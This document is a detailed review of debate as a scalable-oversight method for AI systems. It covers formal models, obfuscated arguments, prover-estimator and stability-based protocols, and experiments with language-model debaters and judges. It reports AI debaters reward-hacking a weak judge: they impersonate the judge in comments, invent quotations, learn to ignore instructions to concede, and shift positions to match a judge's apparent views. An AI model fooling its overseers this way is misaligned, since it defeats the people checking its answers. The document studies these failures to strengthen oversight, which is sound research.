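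In all these models, each piece of evidence is true. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, instead assumes that AI systems can find persuasive evidence for any answer and that the judge ignores how they selected it. Each piece makes the answer it supports more believable, and the true answer gains slightly more or slightly less per piece than a false one. Sornwanee also objects that Kovařík and Carey let the designer choose the debaters' utilities. His debaters mainly want the judge to pick them, and care a little about whether the judge is right or wrong. They announce their answers in turn, and those who backed the winning answer share the chance of being picked.

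With two possible answers and a long enough debate, the result can depend on whether the number of debaters is odd or even. Suppose the truth is slightly easier to argue for, but the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. With two debaters, a first speaker who lies will lose to a second who tells the truth, so both tell the truth. With three, two debaters on one side can outweigh the small advantage of true evidence. If the first two disagree, the third decides which side wins and chooses the false one, so all three end up lying. If the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right, two debaters lie and three tell the truth. Whether two debaters tell the truth therefore depends only on whether the truth is easier to argue for, which is very close to Irving and colleagues' central claim.

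The debaters in these models also know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* confirms that if both debaters know a judging rule that correctly identifies the true answer, the debater who proposes an answer does best by proposing the true one. It also finds that when debaters have to learn the rule from the judge's verdicts, opposed debaters sometimes never learn to give true answers, even in problems where cooperating debaters would make only a limited number of mistakes. Errors by the judge are especially damaging. For any constant d above 1, there are problems in which the best possible learner makes at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k.

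## AI debate when debaters have limited computing power

A debater can know every relevant fact and still be unable to work out what to say. In chess, both players see the whole board, and at least one has a strategy that guarantees a draw or better, but nobody can compute it. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters always find their best move. If debaters are limited to efficient algorithms, a winning strategy may exist but be too hard to compute, and an honest debater can lose to an argument it knows to be wrong.

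### What unlimited debaters can settle

In Irving and colleagues' theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power, the judge is an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one expert shows this judge a solution, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two experts with opposite aims argue for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve PSPACE problems with a modest amount of memory, but may need exponentially long to do so. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

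Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about counting primes. Alice states how many primes lie below 2²⁰⁰, a 61-digit number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left, after about 200 rounds. The judge tests whether that number is prime. Bob can always follow an error down to a single number, so Alice's only safe strategy is to state the true total.

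The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Alice write out every step of the judge's calculation and Bob point to a step he says is wrong. If the calculation has 2²⁰ steps (about a million), the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, even for PSPACE problems.

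These debates are easy for the judge but hard for the debaters. The fastest prime-counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps here. If neither debater can do that much computation, Alice may state a false total and Bob may be unable to tell which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

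### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a similar problem in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could often make a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In such an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

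Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A dishonest debater who denies this picks a number X and claims both that no factor lies below X and that none lies above it. One of these claims must be false, so the honest debater has a winning reply. But to find it reliably, the honest debater would have to learn where the factors are, which nobody knows how to do quickly. If the honest debater guesses and the opponent keeps splitting the range in two, the chance of following a single factor through 20 splits is about one in a million.

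Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work on a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them, so a failure to find one proves little. They were more worried by physics problems, such as one about icebergs, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In these arguments, the dishonest debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with many sub-claims, without needing to know which are false.

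Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so a judge can't simply reject every argument that is. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments about physics, and each already had 20 to 30 steps with much of it still to be filled in. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees only correct steps, as in a sound argument.

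Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only claims that someone could verify with the debaters' resources. This class of claims is probably much smaller than PSPACE. Their evidence that the flaws in debaters' arguments are hard to find is informal, because they did not systematically test whether other experts could find them.

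### Writing out the whole argument

An honest debater can find a flaw in an argument efficiently if the whole argument is written out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore requires Alice, the debater making the argument, to write out all of it. The paper treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions such as whether a study has a methodological flaw. The debaters have learned to predict these answers, so only the judge has to consult real people.

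The honest debater must use a polynomial-time strategy, but the dishonest one may use any strategy at all. The judge names a winner, and the game is zero-sum. The protocol must satisfy two conditions, where s < ½ < c:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of convincing the judge to at most s, whatever Alice does.

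If human judgment always gives the same answer to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues achieve c = 1 and s = 0, so the debater on the true side always wins. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In a contract with 20,000 passages, Bob can examine every passage, and a person has to read only the one he disputes. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

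People don't always agree, so in another version Alice states how likely a human is to accept each step. In a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, she might exclude a study and say that 75% of raters would call it flawed. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. An honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can increase this.

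The number of ratings depends on K, which limits how much the final answer's probability can change when the probabilities of individual judgments change slightly. If K doesn't grow with the length of the argument, neither does the number of ratings. Even so, with K = 1, the published protocol would take about 20 million ratings to settle a single challenge. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

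A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning was short. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

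*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the debaters explore part of an argument and Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one for further debate and earns points by showing that Bob's probability was too high or too low.

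Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can answer this obfuscated argument without finding the error. He says that exactly one sub-claim is false, that he doesn't know which, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

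The full payoff rule is zero-sum and works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces "yes" or "no", and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. In each round, Alice says whether Bob's last probability was too low, about right or too high. She then splits the current claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a joint probability distribution for them.
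3. A random draw from this distribution implies a result for the current claim, 1 if true and 0 if false. Alice's score is the result minus Bob's last probability if she said "too low", the reverse if she said "too high", and 0 otherwise.
4. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of changing from its true value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. If Bob gives false probabilities for a while and then switches to accurate ones, the switch produces a noticeable inconsistency in a stable argument. Because the stakes have risen, Alice gains more from this inconsistency than she lost in earlier rounds.

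The protocol limits Alice to some set of efficient strategies. Bob may use somewhat more computing power than she does, and the proof allows him to call on her strategy as a subroutine. If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the depth of the debate. Conversely, for each strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff over all questions to

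P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. The size of Bob's strategy also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the method is suitable only for arguments with a few sub-claims at a time.

This result leads to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player, the leader L, commits to a strategy and the follower F responds after seeing it. Let R(s_L) be the follower's response. The strategies are in equilibrium if

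u_F(s_L, R(s_L)) ≥ u_F(s_L, s_F), for every s_L and s_F, and

u_L(s_L*, R(s_L*)) ≥ u_L(s_L, R(s_L)), for every s_L.

The follower responds as well as possible to every strategy, and the leader, here Alice, chooses s_L* knowing this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every such equilibrium, even an approximate one, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that she has stable arguments she can complete for nearly all of them. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows her to lack such arguments for only about four questions in 100,000.

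The first version of this work, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### Why the kind of guarantee matters for training

Bob's position in prover-estimator debate is similar to that of a follower in rock-paper-scissors, who can always win after seeing the leader's move but has no single move that beats all three. Training may change Alice while Bob is still learning to reply to an earlier version of her, so their play may never settle. If Bob had a dominant strategy, he could avoid this problem because he would not need a new reply each time Alice changed.

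Another difficulty is that the proof shows a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run this procedure.

Their guarantee also concerns average performance over a distribution of questions. Alice could be right 95% of the time and still answer falsely on every question about a topic that makes up 2% of the total. If developers later use her only on that topic, her average accuracy doesn't predict how well she will do. A worst-case guarantee applies to each question separately, so there is no topic on which she can reliably benefit from lying.

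### Ruling out fragile arguments

Li and colleagues set out to provide both a dominant strategy and a worst-case guarantee. Their protocol also relies on stable arguments but has a simpler payoff rule, under which Alice either wins or loses:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule that everyone has agreed on, such as a majority vote, must lead from these to her answer.
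3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice splits that sub-claim in turn.
5. After d levels, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

In one example, a claim is true if a majority of papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers, and those are among the ones she cites as support. If Bob picks one of her cited papers at random, without knowing which ones she misreported, his chance of finding an error is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

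Suppose each claim rests on 99 sub-claims and the debate has three levels, so the tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice's initial answer is false and Bob's chance of following an error is at least 1/4 at each level, he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, are then enough to catch her at least once with 95% probability, while an honest Alice with a stable argument never loses.

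This last point depends on perfect human judgment. If the judge errs at random in 1% of checks, an honest Alice will lose at least one of those 190 debates about 85% of the time. Developers would have to compare loss rates instead of treating a single loss as proof of a lie.

The measure of sensitivity, called *fractional block sensitivity*, generalises the example. Give each sub-claim a weight t_i of at least zero, so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by this sum. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors form a set with a weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. For 99 papers, the numbers are:

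| Papers Alice cites | Errors needed to reverse a majority | Chance that one check finds an error | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 | 17 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice must cite at least 66 papers. If she cites only 50, she loses immediately because a single error would reverse her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues defend the limit, arguing that people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on uncertain judgments and fails if even one is wrong. But the same limit would exclude a mathematical proof with 99 steps, which has a sensitivity of 99.

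The limit also makes the true answer to a close question almost as hard to defend as the false one. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, and a human directly checks whichever paper Bob picks. If Alice reports this accurately, she is certain to lose. If she says that 66 papers support the claim, she misreports 16, and Bob catches her only 24% of the time. If she defends the false answer by saying that 66 papers *don't* support the claim, she misreports 17, and he catches her 26% of the time. She therefore does better by exaggerating than by reporting accurately. The guarantee for honest debaters doesn't apply here unless she can find a more stable argument.

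### Is honesty really dominant?

Li and colleagues prove two results about the debater on the true side, which are narrower than their description of honest and correct play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. Under completeness, Alice wins against any Bob if her answer is right and she can support it with a stable argument whose sub-claims she can solve. Under soundness, a Bob who follows his instructions has a probability of at least 1/ρ^d of catching any Alice whose initial answer is wrong.

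If Alice has a suitable argument for the truth, honesty is dominant for her because no strategy can do better than always winning, but lying may do equally well. If a weak Bob always picks the first sub-claim, she can lie about the others and still win every time, so training against him gives her no reason to prefer the truth. If developers assign her a false answer to defend, she has an incentive to exploit his weakness. Soundness limits her chance of winning only if Bob picks sub-claims as instructed.

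Following his instructions is not a dominant strategy for Bob. Suppose 65 papers support the claim and Alice correctly says that a majority do, but she misreports one other paper as supporting it and so cites 66. If a human directly checks the paper Bob picks, picking at random catches her error 1.5% of the time. If Bob knows which paper she misreported, he can pick it and win for certain, even though he is on the false side. Neither theorem covers this case, because Alice's answer is right but her argument contains an error.

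A program could remove this temptation by making the random choice for Bob. Even then, over 11 debates, random checks would catch an Alice with a false answer about 96% of the time, but would also catch an Alice who is right but careless at least once about 15% of the time. A system that makes careless errors may therefore appear to be lying even when its answer is correct, so the protocol rewards Alice for accurate details as well as a correct answer.

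### The limit for black-box judgment

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if human judgment is a black box. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can ask the oracle questions in any order. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker with an error probability of at most e needs at least

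(1 − 2e)ρ^d

answers from the oracle. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and e = 10%, this is at least 52 answers. If every step has a sensitivity of 50, it is 100,000.

A single step that rests on 50 of 99 papers shows why. Suppose the checker examines five of the 50. Whatever method it uses, there is at least one paper among the 50 that it has at most a 10% chance of examining, and changing that paper would reverse the conclusion. The checker would usually see the same answers whether or not that paper was changed, and so reach the same verdict.

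The total includes questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what a human would say. It therefore doesn't contradict the result for doubly-efficient debate, in which a person may have to answer only one question. To find that question in the three-level example, Bob might have to go through all 970,299 claims at the bottom of the tree. The proof also assumes that each of those claims involves a different question.

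A checker could do better if it knew something about how the oracle works. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge needs only one query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. Nobody has such a formula for human judgment, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind it. They suggest looking for another way to relax the black-box assumption.

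Chen and colleagues also question whether a second debater is necessary. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. The objection about equal ability is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, where an efficient honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues show that a single system can convince a judge efficiently if the conclusion would stay the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers changed. The judge then needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation, because a judge may have to check every answer if the result depends on all of them.

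Their method requires everyone to know the full structure of the computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice construct her argument as the debate proceeds. But even in that protocol, Bob only calculates a sensitivity and makes a random choice, and the judge's own software could do both whenever the calculation is manageable. A capable opponent is more useful when an argument is fragile but short enough to write out, because the opponent can then search all of it for the one wrong step.

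## Experiments with language models as debaters

Proofs about AI debate apply to debaters that follow a prescribed strategy or play as well as their computing power allows, and a language model may do neither. Researchers have therefore run debates between language models, mostly on questions with known answers, and counted how often the judge was right.

Each experiment has to give the debaters a type, a utility and a strategy, as in the formal model. A debater's type may be a passage that the judge can't read, an opinion that the model already holds, or a greater ability to solve the problem. Its utility may come from an instruction to defend one side or from a reward during training. By default, its strategy is whatever the model does under a given prompt, but researchers can look for a better one by sampling several replies and keeping the most convincing, or by reinforcement learning.

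### A passage the judge can't read

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two debaters a long text and assigned each of them one of two answers to a question about it. The judge read the debate but not the text. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had neither the text nor a debate. Judges did worse when they heard from only one model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, than when they read a debate. Accuracy rose when the debaters were made more persuasive by keeping the best of several replies.

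*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate had a smaller advantage over a single advisor there and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage on reading questions also shrinks once the judge can see the text. This suggests that some of the benefit came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge.

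Debate can also look better than it is when the alternative is weak. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker says that the AI judge in an earlier study believed the single advisor about 90% of the time. If the advisor is right half the time, a judge that believes it 90% of the time, whatever it argues, will be right only 50% of the time. A follow-up study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge and trained a Llama model by having it debate itself. According to the talk, debate was still the only format in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. This gives reasonable support to the assumption that skilled debaters help the judge when they have a text that the judge can't see.

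### When the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues tested debates in which a stronger model's only advantage was its ability. A solver wrote an answer, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table compares debate with a single advisor, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

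| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, with advisor | Judge checked, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

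The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not. The first gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, so the five pairings can't show which matters more.

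In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. The critic was free to agree with the solver, and both could win, so the game was not zero-sum. The experiment is therefore good evidence for having a capable second model check an answer, but much weaker evidence about debaters with opposed interests.

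*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned, opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical developments before human judges. The 507 participants were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The experiment's design builds on *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which also compared debate with a single advisor for judges with different prior beliefs.

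Among people who read a debate, accuracy on the question debated rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among people with a single advisor, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judging from these percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is too wide for this group alone to establish that the true side wins more than half of its debates. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, with a margin of about 15. Combining the debate group with another group who read debates gives an accuracy of 61.3%, which is more convincing. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgments.

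The same debates affected AI judges' accuracy very differently. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044), but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.068) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B (p < 0.01). In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate reinforced the assigned belief, slightly raising the model's accuracy when the belief was true and lowering it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false.

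The researchers also required each debater to stick to its assigned line of argument, because they were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise converge on the same position. A debater that cared only about winning would not need this rule, so telling a model to win may not give it the utility function that the theory requires.

### A model's own opinion as its type

Most experiments record which side is true but not which side the debater believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models, asking each one five times and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated each model's usual answer as its belief.

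The researchers then gave each model a description of the judge, written to conflict with the model's belief, and the model chose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely switched without a description. The switching could come from trying to win the debate or from a habit of agreeing with people, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Facing an opponent had no consistent effect. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often when they had one, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as single advisors.

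This behaviour would be a problem for Irving and colleagues' proposal, in which the debaters choose their own answers. If debaters pick whatever the judge already favours, their choice reveals nothing about their beliefs, and if the judge starts with a false belief, both debaters may defend it.

The judge in the debates was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

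Debaters may also win more often on the side they believe because the judge tends to share their opinions, as models with similar training might, even if they argue equally well for both sides. The judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments without knowing what the debater believed and rated those against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, which makes it less likely that better arguments explain the wins. Debates on questions where the judge and the debater disagree would be a better test. The experiment also can't measure the judge's accuracy, because the questions have no agreed answers.

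Carro and colleagues found a clearer effect of speaking order. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, with 290 debates in each. Kovařík and Carey's model predicts that speaking last can help, but here the advantage may come as much from the judge's habits as from the second speaker's chance to reply.

### Training debaters to win

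A training reward gives a debater a utility that researchers can write down. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both sides of a debate about competition-style mathematics problems. The solver gives a solution and the critic replies in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker Gemini model, fixed throughout training, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the fraction r of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − r, apart from penalties for bad formatting or excess length. The rewards don't depend on the correct answers, which the researchers use only to measure the results.

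| Source of the solver's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The first two figures come from three and four training runs, and the last from one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate beats the judge alone, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

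The critic made a more important difference later in training. Without it, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the solver had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and was doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability would matter most on tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

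The experiment also provides the best evidence that debaters learn to maximise winning. A critic prompted to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. A solver prompted to give wrong answers likewise learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

The critic often won by misleading the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its responses, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the *correct* verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to tell right answers from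 wrong ones. When the judge is a weak AI model, refuting a lie is evidently not always easier than telling one.

A solver can learn to give correct answers even when the critic often deceives the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but the solver still doubles its chance of winning by being right. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. An improvement in the judge's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement in the solver's, or vice versa.

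### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, approximated training with a search. For each of 28 questions in programming, logic and formal mathematics, the group sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model scored the debates.

The search applies backward induction to this sampled tree. In the version without rebuttals, it favours the critiques that most reduce each solution's score, then the solutions with the highest scores after those critiques. If one solution scores 0.9 alone but 0.3 after a strong critique, and another falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, the solver should choose the second.

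On the programming problems, choosing solutions to please the judge made the solutions less accurate, and adding a critic prevented the drop. But selecting the strongest critiques gave no significant improvement over using the critic's ordinary ones. Arcadia Alignment considers this result inconclusive, partly because a search over so few samples can't detect small effects.

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. Both findings could be correct. A solver can discover, over many training steps, a trick that fools a fixed critic on many questions. Arcadia Alignment's search treats each question separately, so it can't learn such a trick.

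### Has training reached an equilibrium?

Two debaters that improve at the same pace can keep the same win rate, so a steady win rate doesn't show that training has reached an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched saved versions of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. Later solvers won more often against a fixed critic until training was about 40% complete, and later critics improved against a fixed solver for roughly the first 25%. After these points, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear sign of cycling.

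This is what an equilibrium would look like, but the test is weak. It compares versions only 5% of the training run apart, so it could miss a slower cycle. A Nash equilibrium also rules out gains from strategies that training never tried. A stronger test would freeze one debater, j, and train a new opponent to exploit it. The most that the opponent, i, could gain is

max over s_i′ of u_i(s_i′, s_j) − u_i(s_i, s_j).

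A failed attempt to exploit a debater doesn't prove that this gain is zero, because a longer or different training run might succeed.

Even a true equilibrium might not produce the best possible answers. The solver trained by debate levelled off 2.6 percentage points below the one rewarded for correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. Their results also don't test the protocol of Li and colleagues, because these debates had no limit on an argument's sensitivity.

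### What a win rate can't show

A win rate measures how well a strategy did against the opponents it faced, in the situations that arose. It doesn't measure what the strategy would do against other opponents or in other situations, so two debaters with the same record may respond completely differently to an unfamiliar argument.

A debater might always lose to a trick that its opponents use in one debate out of 200. There would then be a 61% chance that the trick never appears in 100 test debates. The debater might win 70 of them and look strong, but an opponent that discovered the trick could use it every time.

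A rating based on win rates also may not show who beats whom. If one debater always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, they will have equal ratings after playing each other equally often, although each always loses to one of the others. Carro and colleagues rated o3 highest of their four debaters, but this doesn't establish that it would beat a new opponent or persuade a different judge.

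Researchers can examine some of the branches that a normal debate leaves unplayed. During training, Kenton and colleagues pick a turn at random, keep the debate fixed up to that point, try several replies, and play each resulting debate to its end. Arcadia Alignment's full tree contains 50,000 debates for each question, at a cost of about $500 per question for the debaters alone. But both methods sample arguments that the model already tends to make. If it produces a winning critique once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. Reinforcement learning could gradually make that critique common, so a strategy that looks safe in the sampled tree may fail against a trained opponent.
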